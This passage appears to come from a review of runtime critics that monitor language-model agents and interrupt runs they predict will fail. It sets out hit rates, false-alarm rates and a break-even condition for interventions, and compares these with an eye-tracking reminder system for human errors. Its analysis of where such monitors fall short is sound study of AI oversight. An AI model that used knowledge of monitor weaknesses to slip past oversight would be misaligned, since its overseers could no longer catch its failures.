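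Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how poorly the agents respond to correction, rather than the critic's accuracy. Their conclusion is supported by an experiment with Qwen on HotPotQA, where the success rate was 57% without interruptions, 51% when the critic chose when to interrupt, and 49% when interruptions were equally frequent but random. No threshold for the critic brought the rate back up to 57%. Even perfect knowledge of which runs would fail would have raised success on HotPotQA by only 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running every task twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 6.7 to 11.0 points.

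However, the critic was much less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests. In one pass through 100 HotPotQA tasks, it interrupted 78 at least three times, although Qwen alone would have failed only 42. It therefore raised false alarms on at least 36 of the 58 tasks that Qwen would have solved. The AUROC was measured on single steps from just 21 tasks, and a critic can score well on single steps but still have a very high false-alarm rate over whole runs.

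Delaying interruptions is a partial remedy. When the system could interrupt only after the fifth step, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA was 53%. A similar delay removed the gain on ALFWorld, where early interruptions had helped.

### Ten false alarms for every true one

The quantities $r$ and $d$ combine the monitor's accuracy with the agent's response to an interruption. To separate them, let $\rho$ be the chance that an interruption rescues a failing run and $\sigma$ the chance that it spoils a successful one. If interruptions affect only flagged runs, then $r=H\rho$ and $d=F\sigma$, where $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. The break-even condition becomes

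$$\frac{\rho}{\sigma}>\frac{(1-\pi)F}{\pi H}=\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true alarms}}$$

In the 10,000-task example, the monitor raises about 1,630 false alarms and 160 true ones, so interrupting flagged runs raises the success rate only if the chance of rescuing a failing run is more than ten times the chance of spoiling a good one. In the pass through 100 HotPotQA tasks, interruptions rescued 7 of 42 failures (17%) and spoiled 11 of 58 successes (19%). At those rates, interrupting every flagged run in the 10,000-task example would rescue about 27 runs and spoil about 310, lowering the success rate from 98% to about 95%.

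A better monitor can change this result. A stricter criterion with a false-alarm rate of 1% gives 98 false alarms and 61 true ones, which lowers the required ratio to 1.6. If 30% of tasks fail, the ratio is only 0.5 even at the original hit rate. The ratio also depends on how much harm each outcome does. If a failure does 20 times as much harm as a spoiled success, the required ratio falls to a twentieth of its value.

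Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks to estimate $\pi$, $r$ and $d$ before deployment. For Qwen on ALFWorld, a pilot of 50 tasks gave a failure rate of 89%, a rescue rate of 12% and a spoiling rate of 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and the pilot correctly predicted a gain. But a pilot this small contains few examples of whichever outcome is rare. At a failure rate of 2%, 50 tasks would contain one failure on average, and observing 30 failures would take about 1,500 tasks.

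Permanently stopping a run is the most extreme response to a warning. It can't turn a failing run into a success, and any stopped run that would have succeeded now fails, so the only benefit of early aborts like those of Ruan and colleagues is the computing time they save.

### A reminder for people

*A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors* (Ratwani and Trafton, 2011) describes a warning, based on a theory of goals, that prevented human errors. In these errors, people reach their main goal but forget a last step, such as taking the original out of a photocopier. According to the theory, a goal directs behaviour only while it is sufficiently active in memory. Its activation fades with time, but looking at a relevant cue can restore it. Once the main goal is complete, it no longer helps people remember the remaining step.

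Ratwani and Trafton couldn't measure this activation directly, so they tracked eye movements. Their model predicted an error when a person hadn't looked at the button for the last step and had made many other eye movements since the step before it. Its AUROC was 0.93 on a computer task of filling orders for ships and 0.96 on a similar task for shares. They took the model's weights from an earlier experiment on the ship task and used them on the share task without refitting.

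In a third experiment, a red arrow pointed to the correct button whenever the model's predicted chance of an error was 75% or higher. People with this system forgot the last step in 3 of 180 cases (1.7%), compared with 17 of 180 (9.4%) in a group without it. The arrow appeared in 13.9% of cases.

The predicted probabilities were too high. In the first two experiments, only 58% and 40% of the cases above the 75% threshold were errors. These false alarms did little harm, because the arrow showed people the right next step and they were free to ignore it, so $\sigma$ in the break-even condition was close to zero. The critic's generic warnings, by contrast, prompted agents to reconsider but did not include a suggested next step.

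The comparison group saw no arrows, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from predicting errors and how much came from the reminder itself. An arrow at the last step of every order might have worked as well, at least until people got used to it. Ratwani and Trafton also doubt that their model would predict other slips, such as repeating or skipping a step, because these don't necessarily come from forgetting a goal.

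For a language model, the closest equivalent of the arrow would be to strengthen the task signal when an alarm goes off. Yang and colleagues started their repairs from prompts that the model had failed, so we can't tell from them how often this would make a right answer wrong.
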